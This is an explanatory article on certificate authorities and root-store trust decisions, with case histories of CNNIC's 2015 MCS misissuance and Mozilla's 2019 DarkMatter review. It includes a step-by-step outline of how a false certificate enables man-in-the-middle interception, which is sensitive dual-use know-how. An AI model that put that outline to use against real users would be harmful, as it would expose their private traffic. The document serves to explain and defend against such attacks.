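# Certificate authorities tied to surveillance and intelligence interests

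## How certificate authorities work and who decides which to trust

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites by signing digital certificates, small files that pair a site's name with a cryptographic key. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of CAs whose signatures they accept, and the makers of that software choose which CAs to include. Nearly every encrypted connection on the web depends on this system.

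Because a CA that wanted to help a spy could do a great deal of harm, the people who keep the lists of trusted CAs have sometimes had to judge whether a CA's owners or business partners make it unsafe. They did so with CNNIC, which runs China's domain registry, in 2010; DarkMatter, a security company in the United Arab Emirates, in 2019; and TrustCor, registered in Panama, in 2022. CNNIC kept its place in 2010 and lost the browser makers' trust only in 2015, after a company it had authorised to issue certificates produced false ones for several of Google's domains. Designers of AI systems face a related choice when they decide whose cryptographic signature can authorise a command.

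### One secure connection

Encryption alone would not protect someone opening Gmail, because an impostor could be at the other end of the connection. *Mozilla Debates Whether to Trust Chinese CA*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, works through this example. Google's server first proves, by a calculation, that it holds a certain secret key. It then presents a certificate in which a CA attests that the key belongs to Google and nobody else. The user has to take the CA's word that the key is Google's.

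A browser decides whether to trust a website's certificate by following a chain of signatures. *Inspect TLS* (2026) gives the chain that its author's website returned in September 2026. The site's certificate was signed with the key of "WE1", an intermediate certificate belonging to Google's CA. An intermediate certificate lets its holder sign further certificates. WE1 was in turn signed with the key of a root certificate, "GTS Root R4". The chain can stop there if the root is in the browser's root store, the built-in list of roots that the browser accepts without further proof.

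The intermediate exists because Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, forbids certificate authorities to sign customers' certificates directly with a root in its store. An authority can then keep the root key locked away and use the intermediate for daily signing.

According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Chrome also checks that the certificate is within its validity period, that its cryptography is strong enough, and that the chain does not pass through a blocked CA. A certificate from a dishonest CA can pass all of these checks.

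### Why the weakest CA matters most

The basic design does not restrict a CA to issuing certificates for its own customers' sites. In the words of Princeton CITP, "Any CA can certify to any user that any server owns any name". Google would gain little by choosing the most careful CA in the world for Gmail, since an attacker could seek a false Gmail certificate from a different one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2019), a digital-rights group, likewise said that any of the dozens of CAs a typical browser trusts could secretly issue a false certificate for any site.

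The risk grows with the number of trusted CAs. If sixty CAs each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of signing a false certificate in a given year, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 6 percent. These numbers are invented for illustration. A list of mostly excellent CAs can still be unsafe, because the others' good behaviour doesn't protect against one CA that is willing to sign anything.

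A CA can be misused even if the company as a whole is loyal. Edge (2010) pointed out in *Mozilla and CNNIC*, an article for the Linux news site LWN, that a government or a criminal gang only has to pressure one employee with access to the signing key. More organisations can also sign certificates for any website than the list of roots shows, because a CA on the list can issue an intermediate certificate without technical limits to a company that no browser maker ever examined. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) now requires a CA to get Google's approval before signing an intermediate for an outside operator.

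In the comments on the Princeton post, some readers suggested limiting each country's CAs to that country's domain names. Rob Johnson objected that this would not protect Chinese citizens or guard against western governments and CAs, which Johnson also considered untrustworthy. Johnson preferred requiring certificates from several CAs at once, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. Browsers have adopted neither idea as a general rule.

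### How an interception works

Someone who holds a valid certificate for a site they don't control can read the traffic between that site and its users. For Gmail, it would go like this:

1. The attacker generates a key pair and gets a CA to sign a certificate that pairs the public half with Gmail's name. A disloyal CA simply skips the check on who controls the name.
2. The attacker takes up a position on the network path between the victim and Gmail. Whoever runs a café's Wi-Fi already has that position for the café's customers. A government with power over the national carriers has it for the whole country.
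3. The victim's browser asks for Gmail, and the attacker's machine answers instead, presenting the false certificate. The browser finds the right name and a chain that ends in its root store, so it shows no warning.
4. The attacker's machine opens a second connection, to the real Gmail, and poses there as the victim. It decrypts whatever arrives from either side, keeps a copy, encrypts it again and passes it on.

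The victim's mail works normally throughout. A cruder attacker can skip the last step and put up a fake login page that collects passwords.

Some employers intercept their own staff's encrypted traffic. A reader commenting on the LWN article described a company that added an internal CA to every browser in the office. Its proxy server then replaced each website's certificate with a copy signed by that CA, so the company could scan encrypted traffic for malware. Unlike the company, a spy with the help of a publicly trusted CA doesn't need to configure the victim's browser first, because the browser already accepts that CA's signature.

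Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement* states that an attacker with a false certificate can do nothing without control over the victim's connection. Mozilla concludes that the likely attacks are either very local or very broad, and it names governments as the broad case. Attackers can also gain this control from a distance. In September 2025, it emerged that a little-known CA, Fina RDC 2020, had wrongly issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for encrypted domain lookups. Unmitigated Risk's *Another Sleeping Giant* (2025) explained that an attacker would also have had to hijack the internet's routing to use them.

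Many governments can already divert traffic inside their borders, but they lack the trusted CA signature needed to impersonate a secure website. This is partly why ties between CAs and states cause such alarm.

Mozilla forbids CAs to generate the keys for their customers' websites, so a CA normally never holds a site's secret key and can't use its position to decrypt recorded traffic. To enable surveillance, it has to help someone impersonate the site while the victim is connected. The impersonator must send the victim's browser a false certificate, which carries a signature that leads back to the CA. Edge thought this would make abuse fairly easy to prove, though someone would still have to check the certificate.

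### The root programs and how a CA gets in

Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft keep the most important root stores. Each has a root program, which is a team and a set of rules for deciding which roots to include. Software other than their own browsers also uses these stores. Many Linux systems use Mozilla's, and Chrome on the iPhone must use Apple's because Apple does not let it use Google's.

Mozilla's *CA/Application Process* says the application process usually takes a new CA up to two years. The entire application is public. It includes a description of the CA's practices and its audit reports, including an auditor's report on the ceremony at which the CA generated its root key. A new applicant must also explain why Firefox users need it. Once someone from Mozilla or another root program confirms that the application is complete, a six-week public discussion opens on a mailing list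 that several programs share. Anyone can object, and the CA is expected to answer. Mozilla then announces whether it intends to approve or reject the application, and waits one more week for final objections before approving it.

Google uses the same public discussion, then conducts its own detailed review. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) requires that the CA's value to Chrome's users clearly exceed the risk of including it. Neither company has to explain a refusal.

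Removing an established CA disrupts browsing in a way that rejecting an applicant does not, because everyone who visits the CA's customers' sites sees error pages. Before removing a CA, Mozilla therefore considers whether removal would hurt users more than the threat. Its policy still gives a CA already in the store no more protection than an applicant. Mozilla reserves the right to remove a root "at any time and for any reason", subject to an appeal to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders.

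### The sanctions

Root programs therefore have milder measures than removal. From the least severe to the most:

1. A program can revoke a single intermediate certificate. Firefox receives such revocations through a list that Mozilla calls OneCRL, and the CA's other certificates keep working.
2. A program can impose name constraints, which confine a CA to certain domains. Mozilla accepts the Turkish government's CA only for names ending in .tr, as Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes* records.
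3. A program can set a distrust-after date. The browser rejects certificates that the CA issues after that date and accepts the older ones until they expire, which gives customers time to move.
4. A program can remove the root, and every certificate that depends on it stops working unless another trusted root also vouches for the chain.

Mozilla applies a distrust-after date to the start date written in the certificate, which the CA fills in itself and a dishonest CA could backdate, while Google applies it to a timestamp from an independent public log. Google also sets these dates for ordinary rule breaches, even when nobody suspects the CA of spying. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish CA, reported that Chrome had set one for 30 September 2026 because some of the CA's intermediates broke a rule that a root in Chrome's store must serve only website certificates.

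Microsoft can remove a root, which users can then reinstall by hand, or "disallow" it, in which case reinstalling has no effect. Mozilla can likewise add an entry to Firefox's built-in list that marks a certificate as distrusted. This is not always enough, because a second CA may have signed the same key, and Mozilla might have to ask every CA in its program whether it has done so.

Most copies of Chrome receive a change to Google's list of trusted CAs within 24 hours of its release. A CA's customers need far longer to adjust. In 2017, Mozilla adopted a plan to end trust in Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, and it was still removing Symantec roots in December 2020.

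The sanction a CA faces depends partly on how well it can account for what it did. Misissuance, which means signing a certificate that the rules forbid, covers everything from a formatting error to a false certificate for Gmail. Under Mozilla's non-binding guidelines, if a CA misissued a few intermediate certificates and can list them, Mozilla may distrust only those. If the CA can't say how many there are, Mozilla's minimum response is to distrust the root. Mozilla also treats lying and concealment as red flags, however small the original fault.

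### What a root program can see

Most of what a root program knows about a CA comes from three sources.

The CA writes the first, a Certification Practice Statement (CPS). It publicly describes how the CA operates, including how it checks that a customer controls a domain and when it revokes certificates. Mozilla relies on the CPS to judge whether a CA meets its rules, and requires the CA to follow the CPS at all times. A false statement in it is therefore a breach, even if no bad certificate results. Vague wording has been a problem, so by July 2027 CAs must replace words such as "periodically" and "as appropriate" with definite commitments wherever they reasonably can.

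Before a CA is admitted and every year afterwards, an independent firm audits it against published criteria from either WebTrust, a scheme run by Canada's accounting profession, or the European standards body ETSI. The audits must cover the key's whole life without a gap, starting on the day the CA generates it. For audit years that begin in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will also require a more detailed report describing the auditor's tests and their results. Auditors check controls and procedures, and their reports can resolve doubts about a CA's loyalties only as far as the criteria cover them.

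The third source, Certificate Transparency (CT), is a system of public logs that does not depend on the CA's account of itself. Anyone can add certificates to the logs, and any deletion can be detected. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a near-copy, called a precertificate, to a log, which returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Browsers that enforce CT reject certificates without these receipts. Google can then search the logs for Gmail certificates it never requested. Mozilla treats a logged precertificate as a binding commitment to issue, so a CA can't escape blame by claiming it never made the final version. Chrome enforced CT years before Firefox did. According to Mozilla's *dev security policy* forum, desktop Firefox began enforcing it in version 135, which came out in 2025, after all three disputes. EFF held in 2019 that CT reduces the danger from a bad CA but does not remove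 it.

All of this is evidence about certificates and procedures. EFF complained in 2019 that the standard for admission was "a technical and bureaucratic one", which DarkMatter would probably meet in the end, and that it took no account of a company's history or conflicts of interest. Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations* now advises refusing or removing a CA on "reasonable suspicion" of close ties to a company that deals in spyware or network surveillance. But certificates and procedures may not provide grounds for that suspicion, because an honest CA and one that would obey an intelligence service could publish the same CPS, pass the same audits and log the same certificates for years before the service gave an order. A root program that wants to act before then has to decide what else to accept as evidence of an operator's intentions.

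## Evidence from misissued certificates: CNNIC, 2009 to 2015

Mozilla knew about CNNIC's ties to the Chinese state when it admitted CNNIC's root. In early 2009 a CNNIC employee, liu_yan, applied on CNNIC's behalf in *Add China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) CA Root Certificate*. Kathleen Wilson, who handled the application for Mozilla, asked whether CNNIC was a government organisation. The employee answered that it was not, and that it mainly ran the registration of Chinese domain names. Before the approval, Wilson published a more exact summary, which said that CNNIC was a non-profit body that took orders from the Ministry of Information Industry for its daily business and was administered by the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

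CNNIC met Mozilla's criteria, which covered a CA's usefulness to Firefox users, its checks on customers and its audits. Ernst & Young had audited CNNIC, which operated its only intermediate certificate itself. Nobody objected during the public comment period, and Wilson approved the root.

### The protest of early 2010

The root shipped in Firefox 3.6, and Chinese users noticed it in January 2010. In *Please remove CNNIC CA root certificate from NSS*, thomas92911 asked Mozilla to take it out of NSS, the software library that contains Mozilla's root store. thomas92911's only argument was that CNNIC was "an evil organization", but some of the more than 150 comments that followed made a better case.

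The most common claim was that the state controlled CNNIC. Users quoted CNNIC's own website, which said it took orders from the ministry. They argued that if the government wanted a false Gmail certificate, CNNIC could not refuse to sign one.

Users also accused CNNIC of distributing malware. It had offered a browser add-on that let people reach websites by typing Chinese characters, and many complained that the add-on installed itself without permission and was almost impossible to remove. CNNIC had stopped distributing it in 2006.

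Some users went further and accused CNNIC of already intercepting traffic, but nobody presented a false certificate as evidence. One posted test results in which youtube.com and twitter.com led to addresses that did not respond, which would fit tampering with domain lookups inside China. Another participant replied that CNNIC was not responsible.

Some of the protesters said they had objected late because of censorship. Mozilla had held its discussion in a newsgroup that most people read through Google Groups, and several users in China reported that they couldn't open it. One later found that the page loaded over an encrypted connection.

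Nigg (2010), from a rival CA, asked Mozilla in *CNNIC Root Inclusion* to consider whether the complaints affected CNNIC's standing under its policy. Nelson Bolyard, another participant, thought the malware was irrelevant because a certificate attests only that a key belongs to a name, and argued that CAs will certainly fail if people treat them as judges of morality. This is a good answer to someone who blames a CA for its customers' behaviour, but the protesters were citing the malware as a sign of what CNNIC itself might do with its signing power. One of them compared Mozilla to a bank that hires a man who has robbed armoured cars, on the grounds that he has never robbed a bank.

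Johnathan Nightingale of Mozilla replied on 28 January that Mozilla had never promised to protect people from malicious governments, but that it might well withdraw trust from any CA that took part in interception, whatever its government ties. Nightingale wrote that it would help to have a certificate, signed by CNNIC, that impersonated a site known to use another CA. Counting complaints would not help, nor would asking CNNIC for assurances, since the alleged government pressure would override them.

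Nightingale was asking for evidence of what a CA has done with its signing power (conduct evidence), but the users mostly had evidence of who owns, directs or does business with a CA (affiliation evidence). Gervase Markham, also of Mozilla, eventually closed the removal request as "incomplete", to be reopened if anyone produced specific evidence of wrongdoing.

The rule was fair to CNNIC, but it left detection to the people at risk, who would have had to inspect certificates on connections that looked normal. When one user reported that a laptop had shut down during a PayPal session, Wilson replied with instructions for exporting PayPal's certificate by hand and attaching it to the complaint.

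### March 2015

CNNIC lost its standing over a certificate that came from Cairo. Early in 2015, Mideast Communication Systems (MCS), an Egyptian network company, approached CNNIC because it hoped to issue its own certificates. CNNIC agreed to give it a short-lived intermediate certificate for testing. The sequence below is based on *Maintaining digital certificate security* (Langley, 2015), a Google security engineer's account of the discovery, and on what CNNIC and MCS told Mozilla.

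- Thursday 19 March: The intermediate became valid, with no limit on the sites for which MCS could sign certificates. MCS had created the key on a firewall made by Palo Alto Networks, meaning to move it to another server later. It began testing the same day.
- Friday 20 March: The Egyptian weekend had begun, and an MCS engineer browsed the web from a PC in the test lab. The firewall had an active setting that made it intercept encrypted connections, so it signed false certificates for the sites that the engineer visited, several of Google's among them. Google noticed that day. It alerted CNNIC and the other major browser makers, and blocked the intermediate in Chrome.
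- Sunday 22 March: CNNIC revoked the intermediate and told Google that MCS had agreed to sign certificates only for its own domains. It also informed Wilson before Mozilla had asked.
- Monday 23 March: The public learned of the incident from Google's blog and from Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one CNNIC Intermediate Certificate*. Mozilla's Barnes (2015), in *Consequences of mis-issuance under CNNIC*, opened a discussion of what to do about CNNIC itself.
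- Tuesday 24 March: A CNNIC product manager told the discussion that CNNIC had never before given an intermediate to an outside company, and that its CPS did not provide for doing so.
- Wednesday 25 March: In CNNIC's *Clarification on some media’s claim* (2015), the organisation denied issuing any certificate for interception and said MCS had used the intermediate only for tests in a protected laboratory.
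- Thursday 26 March: The product manager, An Yin (2015), asked Mozilla to keep the root, because the misissuance was unintentional and CNNIC had revoked the intermediate promptly.
- Wednesday 1 April: Google announced that its products would stop recognising CNNIC's roots.
- Thursday 2 April: Mozilla's *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* announced a milder sanction. The intermediate would have expired the next day.

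Accounts differ on how long the intermediate was valid. Mozilla gave two weeks in its first notice. Ryan Sleevi, whose analysis Mozilla drew on, gave 23 days, and Mozilla repeated that number in its final findings. The certificate's dates, which Markham copied into the discussion, span exactly 15 days, from 06:20:09 GMT on 19 March to the same time on 3 April. A 23-day certificate with the same end date would have started on 11 March.

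Google's quick discovery was partly luck. Chrome has a built-in list of the keys it expects for Google's own sites, and it rejects any other key even if a trusted CA has certified it. This is called public-key pinning. By MCS's account, the engineer was using Chrome, which reported the false certificate to Google. Langley thought that false certificates for other sites probably existed too. Most sites were not pinned, and if the engineer had visited only those, or had used a browser without pins, the test might have run until 3 April without anyone outside MCS finding out.

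### What Mozilla found

Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* gives the full findings, the most important of which was that CNNIC had violated its own certification practice statement (CPS). The CPS described no procedure for giving an intermediate certificate to anyone else, and it said CNNIC would issue only ordinary certificates, which cannot sign others. CNNIC replied that this certificate was only for testing and that it had planned to make the necessary changes at its April audit. Barnes called the violation the most troubling part of the incident, because Mozilla had trusted CNNIC based on that document.

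CNNIC had also broken Mozilla's policy, which since May 2014 had required every intermediate either to carry technical limits or to be audited and publicly disclosed. The MCS intermediate met neither condition. MCS had no CPS of its own, and no auditor had checked its readiness or witnessed the creation of its key. Mozilla doubted that CNNIC's next audit would have found the certificate.

The only control left was the contract, which forbade MCS from signing certificates for domains it didn't own. CNNIC argued that this was enough for a test. A name constraint would have enforced the same rule in every browser that checked it, but CNNIC's system could not yet produce one. MCS told Mozilla that CNNIC had given it no guidance on keeping the key safe, so it had chosen the machine it considered most secure. That machine was a firewall that could intercept traffic. Peter Bowen, a participant in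 the discussion, looked up the device's security certification and found that it met the level required for CA keys in several areas but was rated one level lower overall.

CNNIC could not plead ignorance of the rules, because Mozilla had been writing to all its CAs about intermediates for three years:

- In February 2012, Mozilla warned that it might remove a root if anyone used an intermediate beneath it for interception. CNNIC answered that it had never issued an intermediate to a third party.
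- In January 2013, Mozilla asked CAs to search their databases for intermediates that should not be trusted. CNNIC reported none.
- In July 2013, CNNIC confirmed that it understood that knowing or intentional misissuance could cost it all its roots.
- In May 2014, CNNIC listed three intermediates, all its own, and stated that every intermediate beneath its roots was either disclosed or technically constrained.

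These answers may all have been true when CNNIC gave them, if the MCS certificate was the first it had given to an outsider, as it said. They still count against CNNIC because they show that it knew what it was supposed to do. Sleevi added that CNNIC had been slow to fix a different fault, taking 476 days to put the required amount of randomness into its certificates after the problem came up in its application for a second root.

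### Three earlier cases

Interception with a publicly trusted intermediate had happened before, and Mozilla compared the CNNIC case with three others.

| CA | What happened | What Mozilla did |
|---|---|---|
| Trustwave, a commercial CA (February 2012) | Knowingly issued two unconstrained intermediates to a company that wanted to intercept traffic on its own network | Blocked both, and gave all CAs two months to find and revoke any others. Took no action against Trustwave |
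| TurkTrust, a commercial CA (January 2013) | Issued intermediates by mistake in place of ordinary certificates. One ended up in an interception device | Blocked two certificates, and held up TurkTrust's application for a new root for about five months during an extra audit |
| ANSSI, the French government's CA (December 2013) | Issued an intermediate to another part of its own organisation, which signed a further one and put it in a firewall to block websites | Blocked the certificate, and confined ANSSI to .fr and 12 other French domains |
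| CNNIC (March 2015) | Deliberately issued an unconstrained intermediate to an outside company, under a contract that forbade this use | Blocked the certificate, and rejected everything CNNIC issued from 1 April 2015 |

Mozilla held that CNNIC's violations were more severe than any earlier ones, including Trustwave's, even though Trustwave meant its customer to intercept traffic and CNNIC's contract prohibited interception. Timing partly explains this. Sleevi pointed out that in early 2012 the root programs still considered Trustwave's reading of the rules possible. Mozilla sent its first warning to all CAs because of the Trustwave case, and by 2015 CNNIC had acknowledged that warning and several more.

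TurkTrust made a technical mistake that better procedures could prevent from recurring, whereas CNNIC issued its intermediate certificate on purpose. The ANSSI case is the most similar to CNNIC's, since in both cases someone further down the chain broke the rules, but ANSSI had at least kept the certificate inside its own organisation.

### Choosing a sanction

Barnes first proposed limiting CNNIC, like ANSSI, to certain domains. Internet scans and CT logs showed 481 CNNIC certificates for names ending in .cn and 203 for names ending in .com, so a limit to Chinese domains would have hurt many customers. It would also have had little to do with the fault. Barnes accepted this within a week and proposed removing the roots instead.

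Removal would have harmed every website that had bought a certificate from CNNIC in good faith. To limit the harm, Barnes suggested trusting CNNIC's own intermediates directly for some months, while preventing them from creating new ones. Markham pointed out that many users had switched off CNNIC's roots in their browsers, and Firefox would not have applied that choice to the intermediates. Mozilla would have restored these users' trust in CNNIC without telling them.

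Mozilla chose a distrust-after date of 1 April 2015. Sleevi had objected that CNNIC could backdate new certificates, so Mozilla asked CNNIC for a list of all its valid certificates, which Mozilla would publish. It reserved the right to act further if it found an older-looking certificate that wasn't on the list. Firefox's code later included a whitelist, which a Mozilla wiki page describes as a list of older certificates, and backdating does not help a certificate that is missing from such a list.

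Google's response was formally stricter but had a similar practical effect. It dropped both of CNNIC's roots from its products, but for a limited time Chrome would accept existing certificates on a public whitelist. Both companies let CNNIC reapply. In an updated post, Langley added the condition that CNNIC must first adopt Certificate Transparency for all its certificates, and praised its "proactive steps".

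In a declaration of 2 April, CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible" and promised existing customers that their rights would not suffer. A participant quoted the declaration in the discussion that Barnes had started.

The sanctions probably protected fewer people in China than elsewhere. A commenter on Mozilla's announcement said that most people in China used Internet Explorer or a Chinese browser, and that Chrome users there could not get updates because the government blocked Google.

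Neither store appears to have readmitted CNNIC. If neither did, its exclusion would have become complete once the certificates issued before the distrust-after date expired. Industry rules had allowed lifetimes of up to five years, so the last would have expired by spring 2020.

### What the false certificates proved

The certificates proved that CNNIC had delegated its power recklessly, whether or not anyone was honest about what happened in the lab. Google had the chain of signatures linking the certificates for its own domains to CNNIC's root, anyone could read the CPS, and CNNIC admitted that MCS had not been audited. Langley wrote that CNNIC's explanation fitted the facts, but that CNNIC had handed its authority to an organisation "not fit to hold it".

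The case that CNNIC did nothing worse is weaker, because it rests largely on what CNNIC and MCS said. When someone asked how Mozilla knew that the misissuance was not deliberate, Markham replied that the evidence fitted the official story, but that most of it came from CNNIC, or from MCS by way of CNNIC. MCS's managing director offered to keep the lab unchanged for two days so that CNNIC could examine it, and warned that the logs might be gone after that. Two days later, An Yin was still promising to obtain logs and pass on the results. Daniel Micay, one of CNNIC's harshest critics in the discussion, said that logs are easy to fake after a delay of a few days.

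Google and CNNIC investigated the matter together. By 1 April, neither believed that CNNIC had issued further unauthorised certificates, or that anyone had used the false ones outside MCS's test network. Google had found no indication of abuse and did not advise people to change their passwords.

Some participants were less concerned with intent. Matt Palmer argued that accidental misissuance was in some ways worse than deliberate misissuance, because someone acting on purpose has had to get round the controls, while an accident means the controls did not work. This seems right for deciding whether to keep a CA, since a careless CA can expose users as badly as a disloyal one. It does not help establish whether CNNIC was careless or disloyal.

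Neither company gave CNNIC's state ties as a reason. Mozilla noted in its findings that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the government's internet authority, administered CNNIC, but it based the sanction on CNNIC's breach of its CPS and the missing controls. It considered this a response it "could apply to any other CA in the same situation". When a participant brought up old claims that CNNIC was an agent of the Chinese military, Markham answered that Mozilla did not act "based solely on assertions".

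Not everyone believed that politics had played no part in the decision. Micay openly wanted CNNIC removed for serving an authoritarian government. The security researcher Peter Gutmann, on the other side of the debate, saw the incident as a pretext, since other CAs had broken the rules and stayed in the store. The published reasons are sufficient without a political motive, but they don't establish individual participants' motives.

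### GreatFire's reading

In *Evidence shows CNNIC and CAC behind MITM attacks*, GreatFire, a group that helps people get round Chinese censorship, called Google's post "concrete proof" that CNNIC, and by extension the Cyberspace Administration, was complicit in interception. It linked the incident to 2014 attacks on Chinese users of Google, Yahoo, Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's Outlook. GreatFire reasoned that CNNIC had either helped with those attacks or let them happen, because they came from China's internet backbone and CNNIC was responsible for basic national network resources. According to GPS Daily, Beijing dismissed the accusation and called on all sides to "abandon accusing each other without proof".

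Google's post does not support the charge. GreatFire quoted the passage about discovering the certificates, but not the later lines in which Langley accepted CNNIC's explanation and reported no sign of abuse.

The 2014 attacks are poor evidence against CNNIC as a CA. At GreatFire's request, the network-security firm Netresec examined recorded traffic and confirmed in *Analysis of Chinese MITM on Google* that someone inside China was intercepting connections to Google. Users had noticed because their browsers warned them of invalid certificates. A certificate signed under CNNIC's root would have avoided those warnings in most browsers, so the attackers apparently did not have one or chose not to use it.

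The location of the 2015 incident also counts against GreatFire's theory, because a firewall in a Cairo office can read that office's traffic, which is of no obvious use to a censor in Beijing. Every certificate MCS signed led back to CNNIC's root, so the company would have made poor cover for the Chinese military, although Micay suggested that the military would choose just such a distant company. A spy would also have been unlikely to try the method on Google's sites in Google's own browser.

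A more modest suspicion remains, which a commenter on the old removal request raised in 2015. The commenter suggested that a state able to call on CNNIC would not use false certificates for mass interception, where someone was bound to notice. It would save them for a few valuable targets, who would be very unlikely to check which CA had signed. The warnings of 2014 would be expected in that case too, and an engineer's weekend browsing in Cairo is not evidence for or against it.

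## Evidence from news reports: DarkMatter, 2017 to 2019

Mozilla withdrew DarkMatter's signing power in 2019 because journalists had reported that the company hacked activists, reporters and foreign officials for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Mozilla never had a false certificate as evidence against DarkMatter. Its executives called a rejection based on media reports unprecedented, according to a Reuters story that NDTV republished.

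### A security company that could already sign for any site

Faisal Al Bannai founded DarkMatter in 2014. The company sold cybersecurity services to businesses and to the UAE government, and it ran the country's national certificate system. Its headquarters in Abu Dhabi were two floors from the UAE's electronic intelligence agency, then called NESA.

DarkMatter could issue trusted certificates before it applied for a root of its own. The details came out in *DarkMatter Concerns*, a public discussion that Wayne Thayer (2019) opened while managing Mozilla's CA program. QuoVadis, a CA that DigiCert later bought, signed intermediate certificates for DarkMatter in 2016. Name constraints were meant to confine these to sites ending in .ae, the UAE's domain. In 2017 QuoVadis signed replacements without any constraints. Scott Rea, who ran DarkMatter's certificate business, explained that many organisations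 in the UAE used .com or .org names.

QuoVadis operated the intermediates itself until November 2017, when it handed control of them to DarkMatter. On 28 December DarkMatter asked Mozilla to include four roots, two under its own name and two called "UAE Global Root".

Kathleen Wilson, who had approved CNNIC's root years before, pointed out that the unconstrained intermediates already let DarkMatter issue any certificate that a root in Mozilla's store could. Refusing the new roots would therefore not have protected users while the intermediates still worked.

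### What the journalists reported

The Intercept's *Spies for Hire* (2016) reported that DarkMatter was recruiting hackers for offensive work while presenting itself as purely defensive. Its main named source was Simone Margaritelli, an Italian security researcher who described a job interview in Dubai. He said DarkMatter wanted to place probes, including wireless access points, cameras and mobile base stations, all over the UAE's cities. The probes would intercept and alter the traffic of nearby phones and infect the phones.

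More than five other people, each familiar with a different part of DarkMatter, told The Intercept about the company's offensive plans. Most of the sources stayed anonymous, citing non-disclosure agreements and fear of persecution. Two sources were especially worried that DarkMatter planned to become a CA, and the company confirmed that it would soon sell certificates.

Reuters' *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries* (2019), published at the end of January, had better sources. Nine former operatives described Project Raven, a secret unit that hacked people for NESA from a converted mansion in Abu Dhabi. Only one of the nine, Lori Stroud, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, gave her name. Reuters also had hundreds of the project's own documents. Many of Raven's staff had worked for US intelligence. The unit targeted militants and foreign governments,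 but also journalists and human rights activists. One of its tools, Karma, could break into an iPhone without its owner clicking on anything.

DarkMatter was responsible for only part of what Reuters described. Raven began in 2009, and its American staff worked for a US contractor, CyberPoint, until the UAE moved the project to DarkMatter around the start of 2016. Two of the best-documented operations, the hacking of British journalist Rori Donaghy in 2012 and of Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor in 2013, came before DarkMatter existed. The Karma attacks came after the move. Documents that Reuters reviewed showed that by June 2017 Raven had also hacked the phone of Mansoor's wife.

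In March 2019, The New York Times' *A New Age of Warfare* named DarkMatter and the Israeli spyware company NSO as examples of privatised spying. The newspaper had interviewed current and former hackers and reviewed documents.

The Intercept (2019) reported a claim in June that it had itself been a target. A member of the hacking team said they were present when colleagues discussed breaking into the computers of The Intercept's employees in response to its 2016 reporting. Another anonymous source confirmed such discussions but did not say whether they led to a decision. A third had not heard of any such attempt and thought a coordinated attack unlikely. The Intercept found no trace of an attack on its computers, although three years had passed. The sources' accounts are fair evidence that the team discussed an attack, but there is no evidence that one took place.

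### What DarkMatter denied

DarkMatter's chief executive, Karim Sabbagh, answered the reports in a letter to Mozilla dated 25 February 2019. Its central claim, quoted by Packt Hub, was that DarkMatter had never operated or managed "non-defensive cyber activities against any nationality". Jonathan Rudenberg, a participant in Mozilla's discussion, noticed that the letter called the reports misleading without directly denying them. He added that "defensive" has no standard definition in this field.

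DarkMatter's general counsel, Benjamin Gabriel, wrote that the company had never offered Margaritelli a job, had never employed the supposed interviewers, and had no office where the interview was said to have happened. In 2016, however, a DarkMatter spokesman had told The Intercept that the man Margaritelli named was an advisory consultant to the company. The two statements could both be true, since a consultant is not an employee, but Gabriel did not mention the consulting relationship that DarkMatter had already admitted.

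In June 2019, DarkMatter's marketing chief rejected the claim that the company had targeted The Intercept, but declined to deny that the discussion took place.

### Mozilla opens the question

Thayer started the discussion on 22 February 2019. Thayer wrote that Mozilla knew of no direct evidence that DarkMatter had misused a certificate, but that the reports strongly suggested misuse was likely if it had not already happened. The discussion was about whether Mozilla should block DarkMatter's existing intermediates and, as a result, refuse its roots.

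DigiCert, which had inherited the intermediates from QuoVadis, left the decision to the browser makers. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert said the company did not normally sign intermediates for outside operators to run, but would not revoke these on allegations alone. It would revoke them if it received direct evidence of serious wrongdoing or if a root program formally asked.

Several participants thought the case was obvious. Alex Gaynor, writing in a personal capacity, gave two specific reasons. The first was that if DarkMatter had lied to journalists, Mozilla could not rely on what it said as a CA. The second was that a group attacking iPhones through undisclosed flaws probably had similar attacks for Firefox. Gaynor admitted that this was a leap, though "not a big one".

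Matthew Hardeman, who opposed exclusion on these grounds, argued that DarkMatter's openness counted in its favour. A government with the UAE's money could have bought a small, struggling CA through companies that hid the real owner, whereas DarkMatter had applied under its own name. This is a reasonable argument against there being a secret plan to get into the root store, but it does little to address the worry that the UAE might later make demands of an openly run CA.

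Wilson had approved CNNIC's root because the accusations against it, however credible, had no bearing on the written requirements. But in an interim view on 6 March, Wilson said that this rigid approach had left Firefox's users at risk, and that Mozilla should not ignore credible news reports about DarkMatter.

CNNIC is an imperfect precedent for that conclusion, because nothing revealed in 2015 confirmed the earlier accusations of spying. But the case does show that an applicant can meet every formal requirement and still be unsafe.

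### The missing bit

Seven minutes after Thayer's first message, Corey Bonnell posted a finding that anyone could check without trusting a journalist. It concerned certificate serial numbers, which industry rules had required since 30 September 2016 to contain at least 64 bits from a secure random number generator. The random bits make it harder for an attacker to predict exactly what a CA is about to sign. If an attacker can predict this, and the signature method is weak enough, the attacker may be able to prepare a false certificate that the same signature fits.

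Bonnell first looked at the 23 certificates listed in DarkMatter's application. All had serial numbers stored in exactly 64 bits, and the first bit was always zero. A random bit is zero half the time, so the chance of 23 zeros in a row is 1 in 2²³, or about 1 in 8.4 million. Within two days, Bonnell had checked all 235 DarkMatter certificates in the public Certificate Transparency logs dated after the rule took effect. Every serial number began with a zero bit, which had a 1 in 2²³⁵ chance of happening at random. The first bit was plainly fixed, which left 63 random bits where the rule required 64.

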